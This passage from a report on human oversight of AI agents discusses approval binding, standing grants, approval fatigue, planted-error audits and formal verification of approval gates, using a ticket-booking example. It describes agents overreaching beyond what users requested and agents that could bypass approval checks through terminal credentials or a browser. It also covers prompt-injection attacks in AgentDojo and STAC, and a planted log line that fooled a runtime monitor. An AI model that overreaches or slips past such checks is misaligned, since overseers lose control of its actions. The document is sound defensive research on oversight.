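The first condition matters when a plan has branches. Suppose the traveller can approve domestic tickets, but international ones require her manager's approval. If the assistant obtains the traveller's approval and then takes the international branch, the adapter refuses, even though the ledger contains a genuine approval.

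If the adapter records an approval but the airline's system doesn't respond, the adapter can retry with a key derived from that record. This prevents a duplicate ticket if the airline's system recognises the key, but otherwise the airline might issue two.

| Question | EU payment rules | EBL-Core | Guarded commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved? | A payer who identified herself in at least two ways | Whoever the required evidence names | A reviewer, whose identity and credentials are in the record |
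| What did the approver see? | The amount and payee | Not specified | A saved copy of the evidence |
| What did the approval authorise? | A payment of that amount to that payee | One complete action under recorded conditions | One exact item, for a particular path and policy version |
| What ran? | Only a payment that matches the code is acceptable | A used grant shows that the action passed the check, but not its outcome | The record shows what the adapter may send, but not whether it arrived |

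The guarded-commit design therefore keeps more information about the person's decision, while EBL-Core checks more of the circumstances when the action runs. EBL-Core's example also requires approval from several people, whereas the current guarded-commit design allows only one decision source at each approval step.

Bindschaedler and colleagues have not tested their design in a working approval system. They reconstructed approval records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance. A program that checks for missing or misplaced approval steps correctly judged all 999 artificial plans they gave it. These results show that suitable records can be built and checked, but not whether an agent could bypass the adapter. That is a concern because coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands in a terminal that can access the user's own credentials.

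### When the fare rises after approval

Suppose the traveller's original ticket cost $400 and her employer allows an increase of up to $200. A purchase with a single-use grant might then go as follows:

1. At 10:00, the assistant proposes to buy an economy seat on Thursday's 7 a.m. flight for $560 with the company card. Software outside the assistant stores the complete request and displays it to the traveller.
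2. At 10:02, she approves it. The software issues a grant for this purchase that expires at 10:15.
3. At 10:06, the airline raises the fare to $585.
4. At 10:07, the assistant tries to buy the ticket for $585. The price is part of the fingerprint, so the request doesn't match the grant and the software refuses it.
5. The software displays a new request for $585. If the traveller approves, she creates a new grant, and the old one remains useless for the new price.

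The employer's limit would allow the purchase at step 4, because $585 is only $185 more than the original ticket. But the limit and the traveller's approval are separate requirements, and she has agreed only to $560.

The assistant could instead resubmit the original request for $560. The request's fingerprint would still match, so the fresh check has to include the current fare to detect the problem.

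Exact binding also causes an interruption when the fare falls. A purchase at $540 has a different fingerprint from one at $560, even though most travellers would accept the lower price. The traveller could avoid this by approving the same flight at any price up to $600. The approval would still fix the other details, because a cheaper fare might not be refundable.

It is less clear whether EBL-Core would accept such an approval. Wu and colleagues exclude sets of alternative actions, but their example specifies a maximum fee, not an exact one. So a purchase order with a maximum price might count as one complete action if the airline accepted orders in that form.

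### Approving a class of purchases

A standing rule can save the traveller from approving each ticket, but an "always allow" button usually creates one with few limits. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that 15 of 21 production agent systems asked for approval while the agent was running. They warn that "always allow" reduces interruptions by silently widening what the agent may do.

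A bounded standing grant lets an AI act within limits set in advance. For example, the traveller could let the assistant buy up to two domestic economy tickets for this trip, at no more than $600 each, until Friday evening. The table compares this grant with two approvals of a particular flight.

| What happens after approval | This flight at exactly $560 | This flight for up to $600 | Two domestic economy tickets for up to $600 each |
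|---|---|---|---|
| The fare rises to $585 | Needs new approval | Covered | Covered |
| The fare rises to $620 | Needs new approval | Needs new approval | Needs new approval |
| The fare falls to $540 | Needs new approval | Covered | Covered |
| The assistant switches to the 9 a.m. flight at $560 | Needs new approval | Needs new approval | Covered |
| The assistant buys a second ticket | Needs new approval | Needs new approval | Covered |

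Under the standing grant, the traveller has approved a class of purchases but not the particular purchase. A program can later check that a ticket fell within the class, but nobody can claim that she saw and chose that flight. The bounds limit her loss from bad choices to $1,200 in fares, which is two tickets at the maximum price.

A multi-use grant needs the same protection against simultaneous use as a single-use one, or two copies of the assistant could both make the last permitted purchase. Wu and colleagues leave multi-use grants to a future extension, so their 100 trials don't cover this case.

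European payment rules already allow some standing permissions. A customer can put a payee on a trusted list or set up recurring payments of the same amount to the same payee. She must use strong authentication to create or change either arrangement and to make the first payment in a recurring series. The provider may skip strong authentication for the other payments covered. The trusted list is the broader permission because it fixes the payee but not the amount.

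A system could also reuse an earlier approval when the same situation arises again. In the guarded-commit design, reuse requires the same policy version, a matching context and a reviewer whose credentials are still sufficient. The system then writes a new record that refers to the original decision, so the original approval remains tied to its own case and an auditor can tell a new human decision from a reused one.

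Bindschaedler and colleagues used their past cases to estimate how much work this could save. In code review, where the match had to include the changed code and the test results, reusing earlier decisions would have avoided only 0.9% of reviews. In writing assistance, it would have avoided 72%, but about 38% of the reused decisions differed from what the person decided at the time. People therefore did not reliably make the same choice in matching contexts, at least where the choice was partly a matter of taste.

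A broader rule did worse. It allowed some short, supposedly low-risk translations to skip review if they passed automatic checks. This avoided another 8.21% of all translation reviews but added disagreements in 5.20% of all cases:

5.20 / 8.21 ≈ 63%

In roughly 63% of the additional cases, the rule's decision differed from the recorded human decision. A disagreement doesn't prove the rule was wrong, and the researchers did not measure how serious the disagreements were. But someone who writes a standing rule is predicting her own future decisions, and these results suggest she should test the rule on past cases before relying on it.

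### Where the displayed text comes from

An approval can match the executed action even though the approver read a description of a different one. Suppose an assistant writes to a traveller, "I'll buy the refundable Thursday ticket for $560", but its tool call specifies a non-refundable fare at the same price. If she approves after reading only that sentence, the software can bind her approval to the tool call and execute it exactly, and she will still get a ticket she never agreed to buy.

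This can happen even when the assistant is honest, since it may have misread the fare conditions. Asking it to describe the purchase more carefully doesn't solve the problem, because the description is still text the assistant generates, separate from the purchase itself.

Software outside the agent should therefore generate the display from the stored tool call. The fingerprint should come from the same call, and that call should be the one that runs. The display can still include the assistant's explanation of why it chose the flight, but this text should be clearly labelled and kept apart from the details the traveller is approving. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) found that such a display raised the share of altered actions caught from 30% to 98%, but the approvers were 15 language models, so the result doesn't show how well people would do.

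The display must also be complete and readable. A tool call may contain only an airport code, a fare code and an internal number for the card. The software has to use data the agent can't alter to translate these into a city, fare conditions and a card the traveller recognises. If it leaves out the fare conditions, two different purchases could look the same on her screen.

Even a complete display of the call may not reveal its effects, so the display should also include the results of any available preview. The approval record then needs to identify that preview, since the traveller based her decision on it. The guarded-commit design does this by saving the evidence with the version of the software that displayed it. The saved copy doesn't include anything she learned elsewhere, such as from a phone call with the client.

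### Bad approvals

Binding an approval to an action does not correct mistakes in the approval. If the traveller misreads the date and approves a flight for the wrong Thursday, a well-designed system will buy exactly that flight, once, at the price she accepted. Wu and colleagues give the example of a payment request that names the wrong recipient because of an earlier misunderstanding. EBL-Core can detect a later change of recipient, but it will protect the wrong recipient from change just as it would the right one. The record would accurately show who approved the payment, but not whether that person had the time, knowledge or attention to notice the error.

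## How well people use these controls

A traveller can state her aim, see the assistant's sources, set firm limits and read a preview, and still approve the wrong ticket. Whether the controls give her more real authority depends on how well she uses them. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes perceived oversight (feeling in control), behavioural oversight (inspecting the agent's work) and effective oversight (catching its errors). Its experiment suggests that people can have the first two without the third.

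### Inspecting without finding the error

In the experiment, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each used a coding agent to write six short functions. They could submit a function only after it passed tests, and the instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functionality. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another third, it contained an error that made the tests fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining third, the error was silent: the code passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. For example, one function was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

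Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39%. Most of them did inspect the code or its output, as the table shows.

| How far the participant got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

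The largest drop is from cases where participants checked anything to cases where they made a relevant check. In 23 cases, participants only made generic checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. A relevant check in the refund task would have been to enter a charge and an equal refund, which would have exposed the error because the balance should have been zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the error but did not realise what it meant.

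Participants rarely knew that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the error in the code, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking them "Are you sure?" would probably have prevented few of these mistakes. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when comparing the same person's ratings across tasks. The 16 people who caught one silent error and missed another rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the error.

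The researchers planted the errors, and participants fixed from 8% to 75% of them, depending on the task. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks and isn't an estimate of how often programmers catch errors at work.

### Approving actions nobody requested

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied decisions closer to the traveller's. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised a simulated assistant as it took 18 actions over a day that included a trip to the airport. The user's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond what the user had requested.

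Yan compared three permission designs:

- Approval of each action (34 people). The user allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- Automated review (44 people). An AI model had decided in advance which actions to allow and which to refer to the user. It allowed eight and referred ten, including all seven cases of overreach.
- Users' own rules (35 people). Before the day began, each user chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

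The third design, in which users set the limits themselves before the agent acted, protected them least. Users blocked 59.6% of overreach when they approved each action, 53.9% with automated review, and about 40% under their own rules. After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed most of the required actions.

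The main reason is that most of the rules left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "never" rules blocked 31 cases of overreach but also 11 required actions, and the "allow" rules let 15 cases of overreach through. The "ask" rules returned 199 cases to the users, who explicitly approved 133 of them. Those approvals account for most of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group.

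The table shows how often users approved each excessive action when the system asked them about it.

| Action | Approval of each action | Automated review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
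| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The difference in the last column may arise partly because users who had chosen "never" received no prompt, and those who did receive one may have been more willing to approve from the start. But this cannot explain the whole difference. Even counting everything the "never" rules blocked, 60% of overreaching actions ran in the rules group, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve each action.

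The experiment cannot isolate the cause because the designs differed in when users made decisions, how many prompts they received and whether they wrote rules. Yan also added 19 people to the rules group after random assignment had ended. Without them, the differences were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, so the late additions did not create the result. The automated reviewer referred every case of overreach to a person, so the study did not test automatic blocking. No participant risked real money or data.

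Approving overreach can also be a genuine decision rather than a mistake, as when a user who never requested travel insurance wants it once the assistant offers it. The evidence of weak control is stronger in the 56 cases where an "ask" rule led the assistant to request approval for a kind of action that participants had earlier said it should never take. They approved 24. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds, but a rule made in advance was supposed to settle the matter.

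Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control, with no reliable difference between groups. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. Total time, including the time spent setting rules, fell from 142 to 129 seconds, but this difference could be due to chance.

In a real product, such rules would also depend on software that sorts tools into categories. Yan built a sorter with an AI model and simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools in the blocked categories. A traveller who chose "never" for deletion could therefore believe that all deletion was blocked when some tools could still delete things.

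### Approval rates in everyday use

Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions in about two minutes. Programmers who work with an agent all day may face many more, and this can lead to approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic figure, cited in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, was 93%.

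These percentages alone do not show that people approve carelessly. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

According to the software vendor Hyrax's summary of Anthropic's comparison of human and automated review, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier caught 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate did not fall during the session.

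This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue among these studies, but it comes from a company with an interest in the result and is reported secondhand by another vendor. It would be much stronger if independent researchers replicated it.

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. Hyrax infers that users read plans carefully and click through prompts by reflex. That is plausible, but users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

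### Clearer displays and more confidence

If people overlook errors because agents' records are long and tedious, a better display should help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested this with 12 people each. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, its actions and screenshots.

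The participants in the first study were employees of a large technology company who already knew how agents work. They ran three tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. Even so, 10 of 12 completed attempts to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets ended in a wrong answer. So did 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes from a website. In one attempt to order a pizza, the participant believed the agent's log, which showed three items added to the cart, but the cart contained two.

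In the second study, participants used one of three summaries of the agent's work to judge whether it had answered a question correctly. They found the most errors with a summary of the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. For example, a traveller might approve a flight because the agent searched three airlines and compared forty fares, even though it searched for the wrong date.

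The third study tested a new interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The table shows the interface's effects as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two means, measured in standard deviations. Values around 0.2 usually count as small and those around 0.8 as large.

| Outcome | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Time to find errors | −0.65 |
| Accuracy | 0.18 |
| Confidence in the agent when participants missed an error | 0.85 |

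Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a display by how quickly or confidently people use it.

Watching an agent live has its own drawbacks. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied agents on websites designed to manipulate users, for instance with pre-ticked boxes. Human supervision helped agents avoid these tricks, but it narrowed the supervisors' attention and increased their mental load. People and agents together still fell for some of the tricks.

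### When the AI is an "employee"

Reviewers may check an agent's work less carefully if they think of the agent as a colleague who is responsible for it. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 813 managers in human resources and finance. All the managers reviewed drafts with the same errors, but the instructions attributed the drafts to either an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex.

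Across the whole sample, these descriptions had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. Effects appeared only among managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts. In the initial survey of 1,261 managers, 23% worked in such organisations.

In that subgroup, the "AI employee" description lowered managers' scores for finding errors from 0.44 to about 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score accounts for both missed errors and correct text that managers flagged. The share who requested another review rose from 50% to 72%, even though an unnecessary request cost them money. Managers also assigned themselves about 9 points less of the responsibility and the AI system about 8 points more.

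The increase in requests is harder to interpret than the lower score. Wiles and colleagues see it as part of a weakening in oversight, but asking for help is sensible for a manager who has caught fewer errors. These results also come from a preliminary draft. If the subgroup made up the same 23% of participants in the experiment, it contained only about 190 people, divided among three descriptions. A job title may weaken checking by people who take it seriously, but the experiment does not show a general effect.

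### Oversight in a biology laboratory

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The laboratory's team tests how well agents perform ordinary research tasks and reviews the agents' work afterwards. These reviewers have the expertise and time that someone answering a permission prompt often lacks.

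In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly moved at nearly the average speed, so the answer was within the permitted margin and passed. The team discovered the error only when it examined how the agent had produced the answer. An employer who checks only that a ticket's price is within policy could similarly miss that the assistant compared fares for the wrong date.

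The team's lead researcher also had a check for another task, which involved the movement of a fly's legs. The left and right front legs should alternate, so one line on a graph should rise as the other falls. The check is quick because he knows what the data should look like. But if an agent shifts every label by one video frame, the graph still looks plausible.

Passi and Singh's cases show how experts can miss errors, but not how often they do. They argue more broadly that a pause button is little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. They warn that organisations may turn such a person into a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

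### Fewer and better-chosen prompts

A possible remedy for approval fatigue is to ask people to approve only consequential or uncertain actions. Shi and DiFranzo recommend this but did not test it on people.

Yan's automated-review group provides a limited test of whether fewer, more relevant prompts improve people's judgement. Its members received 10 prompts, 7 of them about overreach, while the group asked to approve every action received 18. The automated-review group blocked 53.9% of overreach, slightly less than the other group's 59.6%.

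That result does not rule out a benefit over longer periods, because 18 prompts may be too few to cause fatigue. In Anthropic's comparison, the sharp fall came after 50 or more prompts. But the result does suggest that a well-timed prompt is not enough if the user has no clear reason to refuse.

Yan proposes narrower standing rules to avoid prompts altogether. After a user has repeatedly approved messages to one person, the system could suggest allowing messages to that person while still asking about new recipients. For reversible actions, it could show a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Yan did not test either idea.

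### Automated review instead of approval

Automated review has the best figures of the four remedies. In Anthropic's comparison, it caught 89% of dangerous commands, while people caught 13.6%. Anthropic reports that automated review matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. Yan's study offers some indirect support. The AI model flagged all seven excessive actions and referred them to people, who approved 46% of them. If the model had blocked the actions instead, none would have run.

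However, it would also have blocked three of the 11 required actions, including the ride to the airport. The test covered only one set of 18 decisions, so it is weak evidence of how the model would perform on other tasks. Yan cites another test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond ambiguous requests.

Automated review also does not make the principal better informed. It can protect her from harmful commands, but the developer's model determines what counts as harmful. An automated reviewer can help enforce rules the traveller has set herself, such as no private messages and no optional purchases, but without such rules it replaces her judgement with someone else's.

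The reviewer also needs some independence from the agent. In the coding experiment, several participants asked the agent to check its own work or write its own tests, which could contain the same misunderstanding as the work. Only 4 of the 63 documents Shi and DiFranzo examined clearly described a validator independent of the agent.

### Previews of effects

In 31 of the 290 reports of agents misusing files, the prompt did not reveal the action's effects. A preview can show those effects, but neither the TaskVM study nor the YoloFS experiment measured whether people catch more harmful actions with a preview.

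The studies of agents' records suggest that what a preview highlights matters more than how complete it is. Participants in the coding experiment readily identified errors that came with a failed test and an explanatory comment, but they often missed silent errors despite having all the code in front of them. A preview that starts with a warning such as "this also cancels your return flight" therefore seems more promising than a complete list of forty changes. However, the experiment did not test such a preview, and software can warn only about problems it can recognise.

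### Training and practice

The coding experiment also provides the closest evidence on training. Participants completed three tasks, received their results, and then completed three more. They fixed 27.8% of silent errors before the feedback and 51.4% after it. They were about as likely as before to check something, but they recognised the error more often.

Feedback may not have caused all of this improvement. Participants had also gained practice and had learned from the results that the tasks might contain traps. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Someone who uses an agent that is usually right would have less reason to be suspicious.

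The effect of seeing a failure may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after an error the tests had exposed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence of how fast vigilance declines.

Knowing the subject probably matters more than being familiar with agents. Python beginners fixed 16.7% of silent errors, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Similarly, a traveller might learn more from a short explanation of fare rules than from months of approving the assistant's bookings.

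### What these results imply for E

In the formal-authority model, E is the probability that the principal is informed, e is the probability that the agent is informed, and the agent effectively decides in (1 − E)e of cases. These studies measured how often people stopped a bad action or fixed a bad result. That isn't a direct measure of E, because an informed principal in the model knows the merits of every option, but the rates can still serve as rough substitutes. The table assumes e = 0.9.

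| Rate used in place of E | Value | Share of cases in which the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| Silent coding errors fixed | 0.39 | 55% |
| Dangerous commands caught | 0.136 | 78% |
| Dangerous commands caught after 50 or more prompts | 0.05 | 86% |

Even on the same permission screen, E therefore varies with the task, the person's expertise and the number of prompts she has already answered. Some of this variation is reasonable. In the model, a principal checks less when the agent is usually right, and people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described doing so. One participant in the coding experiment said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth more effort.

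The experiments also cast doubt on the model's assumption that the principal knows whether she is informed. A principal who knows she is uninformed can accept the agent's proposal as a calculated risk or restrict what the agent may do. Most participants who missed a silent error were confident that the code was right, so they had no reason to do either and did not know that their real authority was low.

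A principal should therefore not rely on her own sense of control when deciding which actions need a firm limit. If the traveller would refuse any fare increase above $200, she should have the system enforce that limit, because it will work as well on the fiftieth purchase as on the first. She still has to judge whether the flight suits her meeting, so she needs to see the date, arrival time and fare conditions, and have enough time to read them.

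## Verifying that human authority holds

Suppose the traveller's employer tells its auditors that staff remain in charge of everything the booking assistant buys. That statement combines several claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence. Proving that the software enforces the $200 limit doesn't show that travellers notice a wrong date, and even a traveller who always notices one can't influence a purchase that never reaches her screen.

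### Five claims

| Claim | In the rebooking | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| The software applies the decision rule correctly | It refuses every fare increase above $200 | Mathematical proof |
| Every relevant action passes through the rule | The assistant cannot buy a ticket through a browser or terminal instead | Deployment testing, which tries to get around the check on the installed system |
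| What the reviewer sees matches what runs | The date, fare conditions and card on her screen are those in the purchase | Conformance testing, which compares the system's behaviour with its specification |
| The reviewer can tell good actions from bad | She refuses a ticket for the wrong Thursday and accepts the right one | Experiments with planted errors |
| An outsider can check the record | An auditor can find out who approved a ticket without relying on the employer's word | Audit |

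If any of these claims is false, the employer's statement is unreliable. A weakness in one can also undermine the evidence for another. A traveller with perfect judgement will still approve bad tickets if the screen shows the wrong fare conditions. If the assistant can buy tickets without the check, the log may record every checked purchase but omit an unchecked one that the auditor needs to see.

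The five claims leave out whether the rule is a good one.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

A proof can cover every possible input, which testing cannot do for a sizeable system. But the proof applies to a mathematical description of the system, so its value depends on how much of the real system the description includes.

*Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) describes a programming language designed to make such a proof possible for agents. In most languages, any part of a program can send an e-mail or make a payment. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no checker can correctly determine, for every such program, whether it will stay within, say, a refund limit.

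McCann's language avoids this problem because it has no commands that act directly on the outside world. A program can only produce data describing a proposed action, including its target, parameters and context. McCann calls this description an "intent", although it represents the agent's proposal, not the principal's aim. It is easy to check whether one proposed refund exceeds $500.

Software outside the program handles each proposal as follows:

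1. It compares the proposal with the policy and decides to allow it, deny it or refer it to a person.
2. It adds the decision to a ledger.
3. If the decision was to allow the action, it carries the action out.

McCann used Rocq, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to verify 454 theorems about the design. The few that matter most for authority establish that no action takes effect unless the policy has allowed it, that every proposal adds exactly one decision to the ledger, and that the policy check always finishes if each of its rules finishes. For programs written in this language, the first result amounts to complete mediation.

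| Question about the rebooking | Answer from the proof |
|---|---|
| Can a program in this language buy a ticket without a policy decision? | No |
| Can it buy one without adding a decision to the ledger? | No, in the mathematical model |
| Do the virtual machine, operating system and hardware work correctly? | The proof assumes so |
| Can a Python program on the same computer buy a ticket? | Outside the proof |
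| Is $200 the right limit? | Outside the proof |
| Can several permitted actions add up to a harmful plan? | Outside the proof, and McCann acknowledges that they can |
| Did the airline issue the ticket? | Outside the proof |

The proof also covers much less of what the employer cares about if the policy permits terminal commands, because the software checks the command but not its effects.

The model also omits power cuts, so the theorem about the ledger can remain true even when a real computer loses records. In McCann's speed tests, the database behind the ledger did not force each record onto the disk before the program continued. A power cut could therefore erase the last few decisions after their actions had already taken effect.

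Testing can help check whether the running software matches the model. McCann generated more than 70,000 random inputs and compared the decisions of code derived from the proof with those of the running system. They never disagreed in the reported run. Earlier in development, the comparison had exposed a mismatch in how the two classified a capability, which tests of individual components had missed.

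This is stronger evidence than a proof or a set of tests alone, but McCann works for Mashin, the company behind the language, and reports no independent check. As with LeanGuard's proof, someone also has to confirm that the policy matches what the organisation wants.

### Testing the installed system

Most employers will connect an agent to software they already have, including programs with unrestricted network access. The employer has to test the actual installation to find out whether every purchase passes through the check.

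The employer can start by listing every credential that could pay for a ticket and every program that can use one. A tester then tries to buy a ticket from the assistant's own environment without going through the check, for example with a terminal command, a card saved in the browser or a second agent. She should also switch the check off. If purchases still go through, they do not depend on the check in the way the employer believes.

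A failed attempt shows that one route is closed, but untested routes may still be open. Removing the payment credential from the assistant's environment is therefore better than blocking a list of known routes. The employer can also compare the airline's invoices with its own log. If a ticket appears only on an invoice, the purchase either bypassed the check or wasn't logged.

The approval screen needs a different test, in which the tester changes one detail of an approved purchase at a time, such as the date, passenger, fare conditions or card. Each change should appear on the screen and make the old approval invalid. The EBL-Core tests included 15 checks of altered, expired and reused records, which covered whether approvals became invalid but not what a person would see.

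### A planted-error test

The employer can test whether reviewers recognise bad purchases by adding proposals with known errors to their ordinary work and counting how many they approve. The system must block these purchases even after approval, so that the test does no harm.

Suppose reviewers refuse all 60 of the bad purchases that the employer has planted. Their observed miss rate is zero, but their true miss rate could be higher. If it is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in 60 trials is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

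(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The result is therefore compatible with reviewers who miss about one bad purchase in 20. If the assistant proposed 200 similar bad purchases a year, such reviewers would approve about ten of them. A shortcut for finding this miss rate is to divide 3 by the number of trials, which here gives 5%.

| Independent trials without a miss | Miss rate still possible at 95% confidence |
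|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If the reviewers had missed one of the 60, the upper limit would be about 7.7%.

The limit also applies only to the mixture of errors in the test. If the employer planted 20 wrong dates, 20 wrong payees and 20 misleading fare conditions, each kind had only 20 trials, so reviewers could still miss nearly 14% of the wrong payees. The test did not measure how often reviewers miss kinds of error that nobody planted.

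Independence is also hard to achieve. If six reviewers each judge ten bad purchases, each reviewer's ten results all depend on that person's knowledge and habits. Statisticians correct for this using the correlation between two results from the same reviewer. If that correlation were 0.3 (an invented figure), the correction would divide 60 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7. The test would be equivalent to about 16 independent trials, and the upper limit would rise to about 17%.

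An employer can also mislead itself by repeating the test until it gets a perfect result. Reviewers who miss 5% of errors have a 4.6% chance of catching all 60. Over ten separate attempts, they have about a 38% chance of at least one perfect result. The employer should therefore fix the number of trials in advance and report all of them.

The test must include good purchases too, because a reviewer who refuses everything will catch every error. Planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones, because a test full of errors could make reviewers more suspicious than they usually are.

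McCann's random tests found no disagreement in 70,000 independent inputs, which by the same arithmetic gives an upper limit of about one in 23,000 on the rate of disagreement. That limit applies to inputs like those the test program generated, but an attacker would look for exceptional ones.

### What the record has to contain

After a purchase, an auditor may want to check the assistant's record against the employer's rules. To do this, the auditor needs precise rules and a record of every fact those rules refer to.

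Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how far current records allow this. They used a formal language for writing rules about the sequence of events, the data in each event and the time between events. For example, an employer could forbid the assistant to share a file unless the owner had consented within the past 24 hours.

The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a certain kind of risky action, such as deleting data or transferring money. They then applied the rules to existing recordings of agents. These were 6,803 usable runs by GPT-4o from AgentDojo and 483 attacks from STAC in which a series of harmless-looking steps leads to a harmful one.

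| Recordings | Share in which at least one rule flagged a violation |
|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 70.1% |
| STAC attacks | 71.8% |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 29.3% |

The last figure comes from only 123 runs, and its 95% confidence interval is 22.0% to 37.8%. Even at the lower end, the rules would interrupt too much legitimate work to serve as an automatic block. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using them to select runs for human review.

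The main weakness was in the recordings. In each AgentDojo run, the user writes one message at the start and has no later opportunity to approve anything. None of the runs contained an approval, so the rules flagged every risky action, whether or not the user wanted it. A simple list of forbidden words in tool names would have given the same result. Neither set of recordings has real timestamps, so the researchers had to write their own examples to test rules with time limits.

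Four monitoring programs, one with a machine-checked algorithm, flagged the same 347 STAC attacks. Their agreement is good evidence that they applied the five rules correctly. All four missed the other 136 attacks because those ended in actions the rules did not cover.

Errors can also enter before the rules apply. The researchers' software categorized tools by looking for words in their names. At first, it treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, but those letters also appear in "Slack". Correcting this and a similar mistake raised the detection rate for AgentDojo attacks from 61.6% to 70.1%. Proving the monitoring program correct would not have revealed either mistake.

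More informative records made better rules possible. Consider two runs in which an agent reads an inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one, the payee appears in the account's history. In the other, the account number appears only in a planted e-mail. The final payment looks equally plausible in both, but a rule can tell them apart if it uses the history:

transfer to p is acceptable ⇒ p appeared earlier as a payee or sender in the account records

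In the banking tasks, this rule flagged 24.0% of harmless runs, compared with 44.0% for the general rule on payments. It also detected fewer of the successful attacks, 70.0% compared with 79.2%.

An attacker can exploit the history, though. When the researchers planted one line that looked like an account record, the rule accepted the attacker's payee in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule to trust a payee only if it came from the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. This change stopped every planted line they tried. The two versions gave identical results when the monitor was not under attack, so the employer could not have learned from ordinary testing which one was safe.

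Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event record contain 12 fields: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, state before, state after, and level of trust in the source. An auditor could use these fields to link the ticket purchase to an approval and see what changed. They would not show what the traveller saw when she approved the purchase, so the employer would also have to save the approval screen.

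All of these results come from recordings, so they don't show how a live agent would respond to a refusal.

### Tamper-evident logs

An auditor also needs to know whether anyone has altered the record. A common method is to link the entries with hashes, which are short codes computed from data. In McCann's ledger, the hash of each record also depends on the previous hash:

hₖ = H(rₖ, hₖ₋₁)

rₖ is the k-th record and H is the hash function. If someone changes "denied" to "allowed" in record 17, the hashes for that record and all later ones no longer match. An auditor can detect this by recomputing the chain.

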